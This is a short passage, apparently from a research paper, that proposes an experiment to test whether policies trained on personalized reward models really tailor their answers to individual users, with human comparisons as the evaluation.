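Zhang and He used personal reward models only to select finished answers, and Wang, Peters and colleagues trained policies on rewards computed from known correct answers or reference texts. The missing experiment would be to train a policy on a reward model that predicts disputed pairs well for each user, then replace the user in the policy's input. The policy would answer the same prompts for every user, and each person would compare the answers written for them with those written for someone else. Having the reward model judge the answers instead would give weaker evidence, because the policy was trained to score well on it.
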